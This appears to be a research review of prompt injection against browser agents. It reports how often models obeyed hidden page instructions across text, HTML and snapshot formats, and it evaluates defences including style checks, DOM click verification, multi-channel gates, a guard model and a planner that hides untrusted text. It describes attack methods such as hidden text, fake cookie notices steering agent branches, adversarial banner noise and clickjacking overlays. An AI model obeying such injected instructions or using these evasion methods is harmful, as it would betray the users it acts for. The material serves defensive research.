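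These counts allow a rough estimate of what each format would pass on, based on the 13,718 instances the researchers could place. The estimate excludes instances that had disappeared or would not load.

| Format | Instances passed on | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Full server response, with headers | 13,718 | 100% |
| HTML text | 5,831 | 43% |
| Accessibility tree | up to 2,658 | up to 19% |
| Screenshot | at least 236 | at least 2% |

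The figure for the accessibility tree is a maximum. Some of the instructions were in attributes that never reach the tree, and `aria-hidden`, which the study did not record, would remove others. The HTML figure includes a few hundred instances in files such as `sitemap.xml`, which an agent would see only if it opened them. The tree filters out most of the instructions found on real pages but may still pass on several times as many as a screenshot.

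### Obedience in four formats

The researchers then tested whether models obeyed the instructions. They randomly picked 100 different instructions, each with a page that contained it, and asked 13 models to summarise every page in four formats, for 5,200 runs. They read each response and counted the attack as successful if the model followed the planted instruction instead of the request for a summary.

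The plain-text version was the page after BeautifulSoup, a common text-extraction tool, had stripped out the HTML. The HTML version kept tags, scripts and comments, and the raw response also included the headers. The snapshot was a text description of the rendered page made by Playwright, a tool for controlling browsers. The counts in the table are inferred from the published percentages.

| Format | Attack succeeded | Run failed with an error | Success rate without failed runs |
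|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 3.9% (51 of 1,300) | 0.7% | 4.0% |
| HTML | 1.1% (14) | 20.3% | 1.4% |
| Snapshot | 1.1% (14) | 3.5% | 1.1% |
| Raw response | 0.2% (2) | 25.8% | 0.2% |

The errors occurred because the HTML and raw responses were too long for some models. Khodayari and colleagues warn that a low rate in those formats may mean only that the model gave no usable answer. But the errors don't explain the whole gap. The most susceptible group, three small models with at most 8 billion parameters, obeyed in 8.0% of plain-text runs. If all the failed HTML runs had completed and the models had obeyed in 8.0% of them, the HTML total would have been about 35, still below 51.

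The published totals also imply that the small models account for about 26 of the 30 successful injections outside plain text. The ten other models, which include GPT-5.4, obeyed the hidden instructions in 27 of 1,000 plain-text runs (2.7%) and in about 4 of 3,000 runs with the other formats (about 0.1%).

The sample is smaller than the 5,200 runs suggest, because all 13 models received the same 100 pages. A few effective instructions could account for much of the 51, and the researchers don't report results by instruction.

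The closed-source models also flagged the planted text in 25.1% of runs, and the small models did so in 4.8%. In six runs, the model identified the instruction but followed it anyway, for instance by switching to German.

### What "snapshot" means here

The snapshot is close to an accessibility tree. Khodayari and colleagues cite a Playwright method called SnapshotForAI. Playwright's *Release notes* describe an "ai" mode of the function that produces its "aria snapshots", which *Snapshot testing* defines as representations of a page's accessibility tree. Playwright also supplies such snapshots to AI agents through a separate tool. The format shown in Playwright's *Snapshots* is much like the four-line listing of the kettle shop.

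An older Playwright method, now deprecated, read the browser's own accessibility tree, according to Playwright's *Accessibility*. The newer snapshots come from a script that goes through the DOM and applies similar rules itself, so they can differ from that tree. A 2025 change to the script, *chore(breaking): do not include hidden elements in aria snapshot*, made it skip zero-size elements, which the W3C rules would normally keep.

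A version of the script adapted for another library, in Docs.rs' *browser-use 0.2.3*, keeps an element that `aria-hidden` would remove from the browser's tree if the element takes up space on the page. It doesn't test for opacity, contrast or font size, so it would also keep text hidden by the most common techniques. This adapted code may differ from the version that the researchers ran. The 1.1% is therefore reasonable evidence about text trees in general, but it doesn't measure the tree that Chrome builds.

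### Did the models resist, or was the text missing?

Khodayari and colleagues explain the pattern by arguing that markup, comments and styles show a model that text is hidden or out of place, and that plain text removes those signs. A simpler possibility is that some formats had already filtered out the hidden instructions, so the model was less likely to receive them rather than less likely to follow them.

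Models obeyed fewer payloads in HTML than in extracted text, even though they received at least as many. HTML contains all the words that remain after the tags are stripped, plus comments and structured data that text extraction normally drops, so filtering can't explain the difference. This supports the researchers' explanation, but length could also be the cause. An instruction is a much smaller part of a long HTML file than of a short text, and the experiment did not hold length constant.

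For snapshots, either explanation could hold. Text hidden with `display:none` is in the plain text but missing from the snapshot, and the researchers don't report how many of the 100 instructions survived in each format. Judging roughly from the whole data set, plain text should carry up to 2,939 of the instances found in HTML elements. A snapshot would drop the 281 with excluded styles and, depending on its version, up to 851 tiny elements, or 10% to 39% of the total. If the 100 test pages had the same mix and all payloads were equally persuasive, filtering alone would have cut the successes from 51 to between 31 and 46, but the actual number was 14.

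That calculation suggests that filtering is only part of the answer, but it rests on a sample whose make-up is unknown. The 100 instructions were all different, so the widely copied ones that dominate the data set counted only once each. If the researchers made the snapshots from live pages, some of the text may also have disappeared before they did so. However, the closed-source and medium-sized models still flagged injections at relatively high rates in snapshots, so the snapshots must have contained at least some of the payloads.

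Structural cues are a less convincing explanation for snapshots than for HTML, because the standard snapshot, like the tree itself, doesn't mark text as tiny, pale or covered. A planted sentence would appear as a paragraph like any other, though it might still stand out because it is a separate entry rather than part of a continuous text. Searching each of the 1,300 snapshot inputs for the planted text and counting only the runs that contained it would have distinguished between the two explanations.

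None of these rates can be used as an attack success rate for agents. A model that summarises a page has nothing to click and no account to misuse, and Khodayari and colleagues did not measure whether an obeyed instruction would affect an agent's later actions. Most of the texts weren't designed to do that. For example, making a model print random numbers ruins its summary but doesn't leak a password. The instructions were also fixed strings that weren't tuned to a particular model, unlike AdvAgent's trained payloads.

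## Can page structure be used to check what the screen shows?

Page structure can expose an attacker who controls only part of a page, such as an advertiser whose image imitates a cookie notice, but not a page author who puts the same false content in both the pixels and the markup. In the experiments so far, agents read the structure and had to judge it on their own. Several defences leave less to the agent's judgement. Some compare the structure with the rendered page before the agent acts, and others limit what the agent may do after reading untrusted text.

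### Finding text that nobody can see

The rules that hide an element may lie outside the markup, so the prototype in *The Cognitive Firewall* gets each element's computed style from the browser, meaning the final values after all the rules are combined. Its principle is that the agent should not reason over text the user can't see, so the design blocks a page if any text has an opacity below 0.1, has a font size near zero or lies outside the window. It makes exceptions for `aria-label` and for content further down the page, since ordinary sites contain both.

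The developers generated 1,000 samples, including 678 attacks, 240 of which hid text through styling. The style check blocked 89 attacks. If all 89 hid text this way, the check caught 37% of the attacks it was built for. It may have missed some because the published procedure tests only opacity and font size, while some samples hid text behind other elements. In the survey of real pages by Khodayari and colleagues, about half of the hidden instructions used a font of 1 pixel or less, so such a check would have some use on the open web even though it ignores low contrast.

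Two further layers provide most of the protection. A language model on a server checks the remaining text for signs of manipulation, and a fixed rule in the browser blocks requests to unapproved addresses and types of request that the user's task doesn't need.

| Layers switched on | Attacks that got through | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Style check | 86.9% | 0.06 ms |
| Style check and language model | 39.2% | about 288 ms |
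| All three | 0.88% | about 517 ms |

The complete system wrongly blocked 1.7% of harmless tasks, and the developers attribute these errors to the list of approved addresses. They give no separate false-alarm rate for the style check, although menus that fade in and text for screen readers could trigger it. They also tested an attacker who knew the rules and split the payload into single-character elements. The style check blocked none of these attacks, but the other two layers stopped them all.

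### Checking a click against the DOM

A structural check can also test whether an agent is about to click the intended element. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, added such a check to an agent that already had strong protection against injected instructions. In that agent, a planning model writes the program of actions before the agent looks at the screen, including branches for different situations. A separate model then looks at the screen and supplies the information the program needs, such as whether a cookie notice is visible and where its button is. Since the planner never sees the page, injected instructions can't add an action to the program.

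A payload can still influence which branch the program takes. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering and demonstrated it with advertisements that looked like cookie notices. Almost every browsing plan includes a step for closing such notices, so the attacker can predict that the agent will look for one. The screen-reading model found the fake notice, and the agent's click led to the attacker's site.

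The DOM check gives a separate model the page's DOM text, the proposed click position and the instruction that led to the click. That model looks for mismatches, such as a "cookie button" inside an advertising slot. A stronger version adds another model that checks the screenshot.

| Check | Attack | Attacks flagged | Harmless tasks flagged | Cost for 17 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | $5.40 |
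| DOM | Static image advertisement | 6 of 10 | 4 of 17 | $11.57 |
| DOM and screenshot | Advertisement with its own markup | 5 of 10 | 3 of 17 | $18.37 |

The DOM check roughly doubled the cost. This counts up to five attempts per task but leaves out the screen-reading model, which ran locally.

Six detections in ten runs is compatible with a true detection rate anywhere from 26% to 88%. Some of the other four runs may have had nothing to flag. Foerster and colleagues report that the attack sometimes failed because the plan had searched the page for a real button, which a static image advertisement can't contain. The false-alarm figures count any alarm within five attempts. Three of the eight browser tasks had one, but none had one on the first attempt. In nearly all the false alarms, the checker mistook a genuine cookie notice for a fake.

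The check worked on static advertisements because the advertiser supplied only a picture and a link, which the advertising network's standard markup wrapped in a frame labelled "Advertisement". The checker received that label. Other advertising formats accept the advertiser's own HTML. The checker's DOM text included only the innermost elements of the page, so it contained the advertiser's markup, which described a cookie notice, instead of the label. Foerster and colleagues say that the DOM check fails against this format but give no rate for it alone.

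They also built an attack that did not change the page structure. They added a calculated pattern of noise to a banner, which made the screen-reading model choose the wrong link elsewhere on the page and give a believable reason for it. The link was genuine, and its DOM entry matched the screen. The attack passed both the DOM check and the screenshot check, although the researchers had made the checks sensitive enough to raise many false alarms. They show only one example, so the attack's reliability is unknown, but the failure has a general cause. The DOM can confirm that a link exists at a position, but not that it is the link the user needs.

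Planning without seeing the screen also makes the agent less capable. Of 109 desktop tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had completed without this protection, it completed 31 on the first attempt with it and 62 within five attempts.

### When the page changes before the click

Each of these checks covers a single moment, and the page can change before the agent clicks. Suppose a script on the kettle shop's page waits until the agent has taken its screenshot, then lays a fully transparent element over "Add to basket". The overlay would receive the agent's click, as in clickjacking. A second screenshot just before the click wouldn't help, because the two images would be identical. Foerster and colleagues' agent compares the screen before and after each action, which shows whether the click had an effect but not which element received it.

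A fresh copy of the DOM would contain the new element, but some checks would still miss it. An empty container with no role and no text normally has no entry in the accessibility tree, so checking only the tree would not reveal the overlay. Checking the button's entry would also find nothing wrong, because the button is still there with the same label and position. The software would have to query the browser for the topmost element at the exact point of the click and compare it with the element the agent chose.

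Even that leaves two gaps. The page's script can run again between the check and the click, unless the software does both in one uninterrupted step. The script can also change what the genuine button does without adding an overlay, and code attached to a button this way doesn't appear in the DOM text. *The Cognitive Firewall* addresses the timing problem by intercepting the network request that an action produces just before the browser sends it. This check doesn't depend on which element received the click, but it covers only the request's destination and type.

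### Requiring several kinds of evidence

Zhang, Zheng and Yang (2026), in *Hallucination as Exploit*, combine the DOM, the text on the screen and the accessibility tree in a single decision. They start from the observation that an agent doesn't need to obey an instruction to do harm. It can also act on a false belief, such as that a payment page is the official one. Their system therefore treats the model's own statements about the page as worthless for granting permission. It works in four steps:

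1. The agent proposes an action, such as clicking a button labelled "Pay".
2. A fixed list gives the facts that must hold for that type of action. For a click, an element with that label must exist at that position, it must fit the task, and it must come from a safe source.
3. Three programs look for evidence. One reads the DOM, one reads text from the image (optical character recognition, or OCR) and one reads the accessibility tree. Each records what it found, where, how confident it is, and whether the source is trusted.
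4. A gate made of ordinary code, with no model in it, allows the action, asks the user or blocks it.

The gate accepts a fact about origin only if at least one program reports a trusted source and none reports an untrusted one. A single report of an untrusted source stops the action.

The researchers attacked each program with 100 constructed examples per type of attack. The table shows selected results, including the two tests with and without the rule that an entry in the tree must have a counterpart in the DOM.

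| Constructed attack | Program attacked | Program fooled, before fixes | Program fooled, after fixes | Passed the gate, after fixes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Markup that misstates its own origin | DOM | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Mismatched `aria-label` | DOM | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Hidden element | DOM | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Overlay made with style rules | DOM | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| False name in the tree | Tree | 100% | 100% | 0% |
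| False role in the tree | Tree | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Node only in the tree, DOM rule on | Tree | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Node only in the tree, DOM rule off | Tree | 100% | 100% | 25% |

The program that reads the accessibility tree accepted a false name or role every time, even after the fixes. The gate still blocked those actions because it didn't rely on the tree alone. Without the DOM rule, a quarter of the nodes that appeared only in the tree got through. Such nodes should be uncommon on the web, since the browser builds the tree mainly from the DOM, but an Android app can add one to its own tree.

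All of the examples were synthetic, and the researchers wrote both the attacks and the fixes. In the final test, none of the 1,700 examples across 17 types of attack passed the gate. But nearly every rate for an individual type is exactly 0% or 100%, so the 100 examples of each type were probably very similar. Even if they were independent, zero successes in 100 would allow a true success rate of up to about 3.6% for that type, and if they were near copies, the test is weak evidence about new variants.

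Tests of the whole system gave similar results. In 200 constructed tasks, the gate stopped all 140 unsafe actions and allowed all 60 harmless tasks. When it consulted only one of the three programs, 40% of the attacks that relied on a false belief got through. In a live browser, the gate stopped all 85 unsafe actions and allowed 30 of 35 harmless ones. It referred the other five, all page loads, to the user because it couldn't verify the address. Collecting the evidence took less than 200 milliseconds per task and needed no extra calls to a language model. These figures don't measure how often a model would propose an unsafe action.

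### A guard model with both inputs

*WARD* (Cao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses a trained model instead of the fixed rules that Zhang, Zheng and Yang used. At each step, the model receives the user's request, the screenshot and the HTML. It returns a verdict, the attacker's apparent goal and which input contains the payload. Because it receives both the screenshot and the HTML, it can look for payloads drawn as pixels and payloads hidden in the HTML.

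The training set has 177,585 samples from 709 web addresses and 10 imitation platforms, such as email and messaging services. The researchers planted payloads in the HTML, in the screenshot or in both. About half of the samples are harmless, and many of these show an ordinary notice in the same kind of pop-up or banner that attacks use, so the guard can't just learn to treat every pop-up as an attack. A further 10,500 attacks included instructions aimed at the guard. In the last stage of training, a second model rewrote attacks until some got past the guard, which was then trained on them.

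Cao, Chen and colleagues report nearly perfect detection on benchmarks not used in training, few false alarms, and no added delay because the guard runs alongside the agent. They also tested general models as guards, and the results show how hard the task is. The false-alarm rates below follow from the published accuracy and detection rates, given that half of the main test set is harmless.

| Model used as guard | Attacks detected, main test | Harmless samples flagged, main test | EIA's planted fields detected | VPI-Bench attacks detected |
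|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 92.1% | 5.1% | 100% | 85.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 96.5% | 3.8% | 99.9% | 93.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 97.4% | 16.5% | 100% | 95.4% |
| Qwen 3.5, 2B | 85.2% | 20.2% | 83.4% | 64.4% |

The large models found the planted form fields from EIA almost every time, although the same kind of field had fooled an agent that wasn't looking for it. But a guard runs at every step, so a false-alarm rate of 5% per step would cause at least one false alarm in about 40% of ten-step tasks, if the alarms were independent.

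WARD learns what attacks look like in either of its two inputs, but it doesn't test whether the inputs agree. In the 2026 adaptive benchmark, rewritten pop-ups got past it in more than nine out of ten runs.

### Keeping strangers' text from the planner

Prudentia, a planner designed by Kolluri and colleagues, uses page structure to separate text by author and does not try to recognise attacks. On copies of GitLab and Reddit, the researchers marked posts and issue descriptions in the accessibility tree as untrusted, and buttons and text fields as trusted. The software then replaced each untrusted passage with a variable that the agent can refer to without reading the passage. The agent sees that a post exists and which button upvotes it, but not the post's text.

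The agent may open a variable, but the software treats everything the agent does afterwards as untrusted and requires the user to approve each click, keystroke or change of page. Alternatively, the agent can ask the user to vouch for the text, which then counts as trusted.

Kolluri and colleagues tested four OpenAI models on 84 cases from WASP, a benchmark of injection attacks against browser agents. They counted an attack as successful whenever it diverted the agent, even if the agent never reached the attacker's goal.

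| Site | Attacks that worked, ordinary agent | Attacks that worked, Prudentia | User's tasks completed, ordinary agent | User's tasks completed, Prudentia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitLab | 14.6–29.2% | 0% | 62.5–72.9% | 72.9–85.4% |
| Reddit | 36.1–61.1% | 0% | 25.0–47.2% | 50.0–63.9% |

Prudentia needed no approvals from the user and took about as many steps as the ordinary agent. It completed at least as many tasks with every model because the payloads could no longer distract it.

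The benchmark suits this design unusually well because the user only asked the agent to post a comment or upvote a post, and neither requires reading what a stranger wrote. In RedTeamCUA, the user asked the agent to follow advice on the page, which is impossible without opening the variable. Results on AgentDojo, a benchmark of tasks such as handling email and bank payments, give a better idea of how much the design limits what an agent can do without help. With the model o3-mini, Prudentia completed 59.1% of tasks without asking a person anything. An ordinary agent that needed approval for every consequential action completed 24.3% without asking.

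Asking the user to vouch for text brings back the problem of hidden content, because the user sees the rendered post on the page while the variable holds the text from the tree, which may include an off-screen line. The request would have to show the variable's actual contents. Kolluri and colleagues leave the design of these requests to future work and warn that attackers could try to manipulate what the requests display.

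The separation also depends on knowing which parts of each site come from strangers. The researchers knew this for two sites. The accessibility tree doesn't record who wrote what, so a general browser agent would need rules for every site or another source of that information.

### When one author writes every channel

Comparing the screenshot, the DOM and the accessibility tree can reveal an attack when the attacker can change one of them but not the others. The maker of a static advertisement controls the picture but not the ad network's label, and a payload in transparent text changes the DOM without changing the screen, so both leave a contradiction. The fake "Update required" notice on the kettle shop's page leaves none, because its heading reads the same in all three.

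Zhang, Zheng and Yang give a formula for the benefit of combining channels, in which ε is the chance that an attack fools one program. If the errors are independent, the chance that an attack fools both is the product:

```
two programs, independent errors:   0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01
two programs, the same cause:       up to 0.1
```

Someone who writes the whole page can make both channels fail at once. The researchers tested this by attacking the tree and the on-screen text together, with the relevant fixes switched off so that either program would fail on its own. All 100 attacks passed the gate. With the fixes on, none of 300 combined attacks did. They conclude that each channel has to withstand attack separately, and that the formula no longer applies if an attacker controls the DOM, the pixels, the tree and the record of where the page came from.

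Passing a consistency check can even be weak evidence that a page is hostile. Suppose 5% of honest pages fail the check because they contain labels for screen readers or menus that fade in, while careful attackers who control every channel always pass. Passing then raises the odds that a page is hostile by a factor of 1/0.95, or about 5%. The check still helps overall if many attackers are careless or control only one channel, and the survey of real pages suggests that most writers of web injections today use hidden text.

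A page's author can't write the browser's own record of the address that the page, or a frame inside it, came from. Zhang, Zheng and Yang's gate for blocking unsafe actions relies on such records, the user's instruction and a list of approved addresses kept outside the page. When they replayed benchmark cases with evidence they assumed to be correct, the gate blocked all 4,805 unsafe actions. After they removed the labels marking whether a source is trusted, it let all of them through, although the evidence about what was on the page was as accurate as before.

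The browser's record of origin can't distinguish a customer's review from the shop's own text, because both come from the shop's address. Kolluri and colleagues needed knowledge of the site's layout to tell them apart. A list of approved addresses also does little against an approved site whose owner is dishonest, and the user has to answer a question whenever an honest site isn't on the list.
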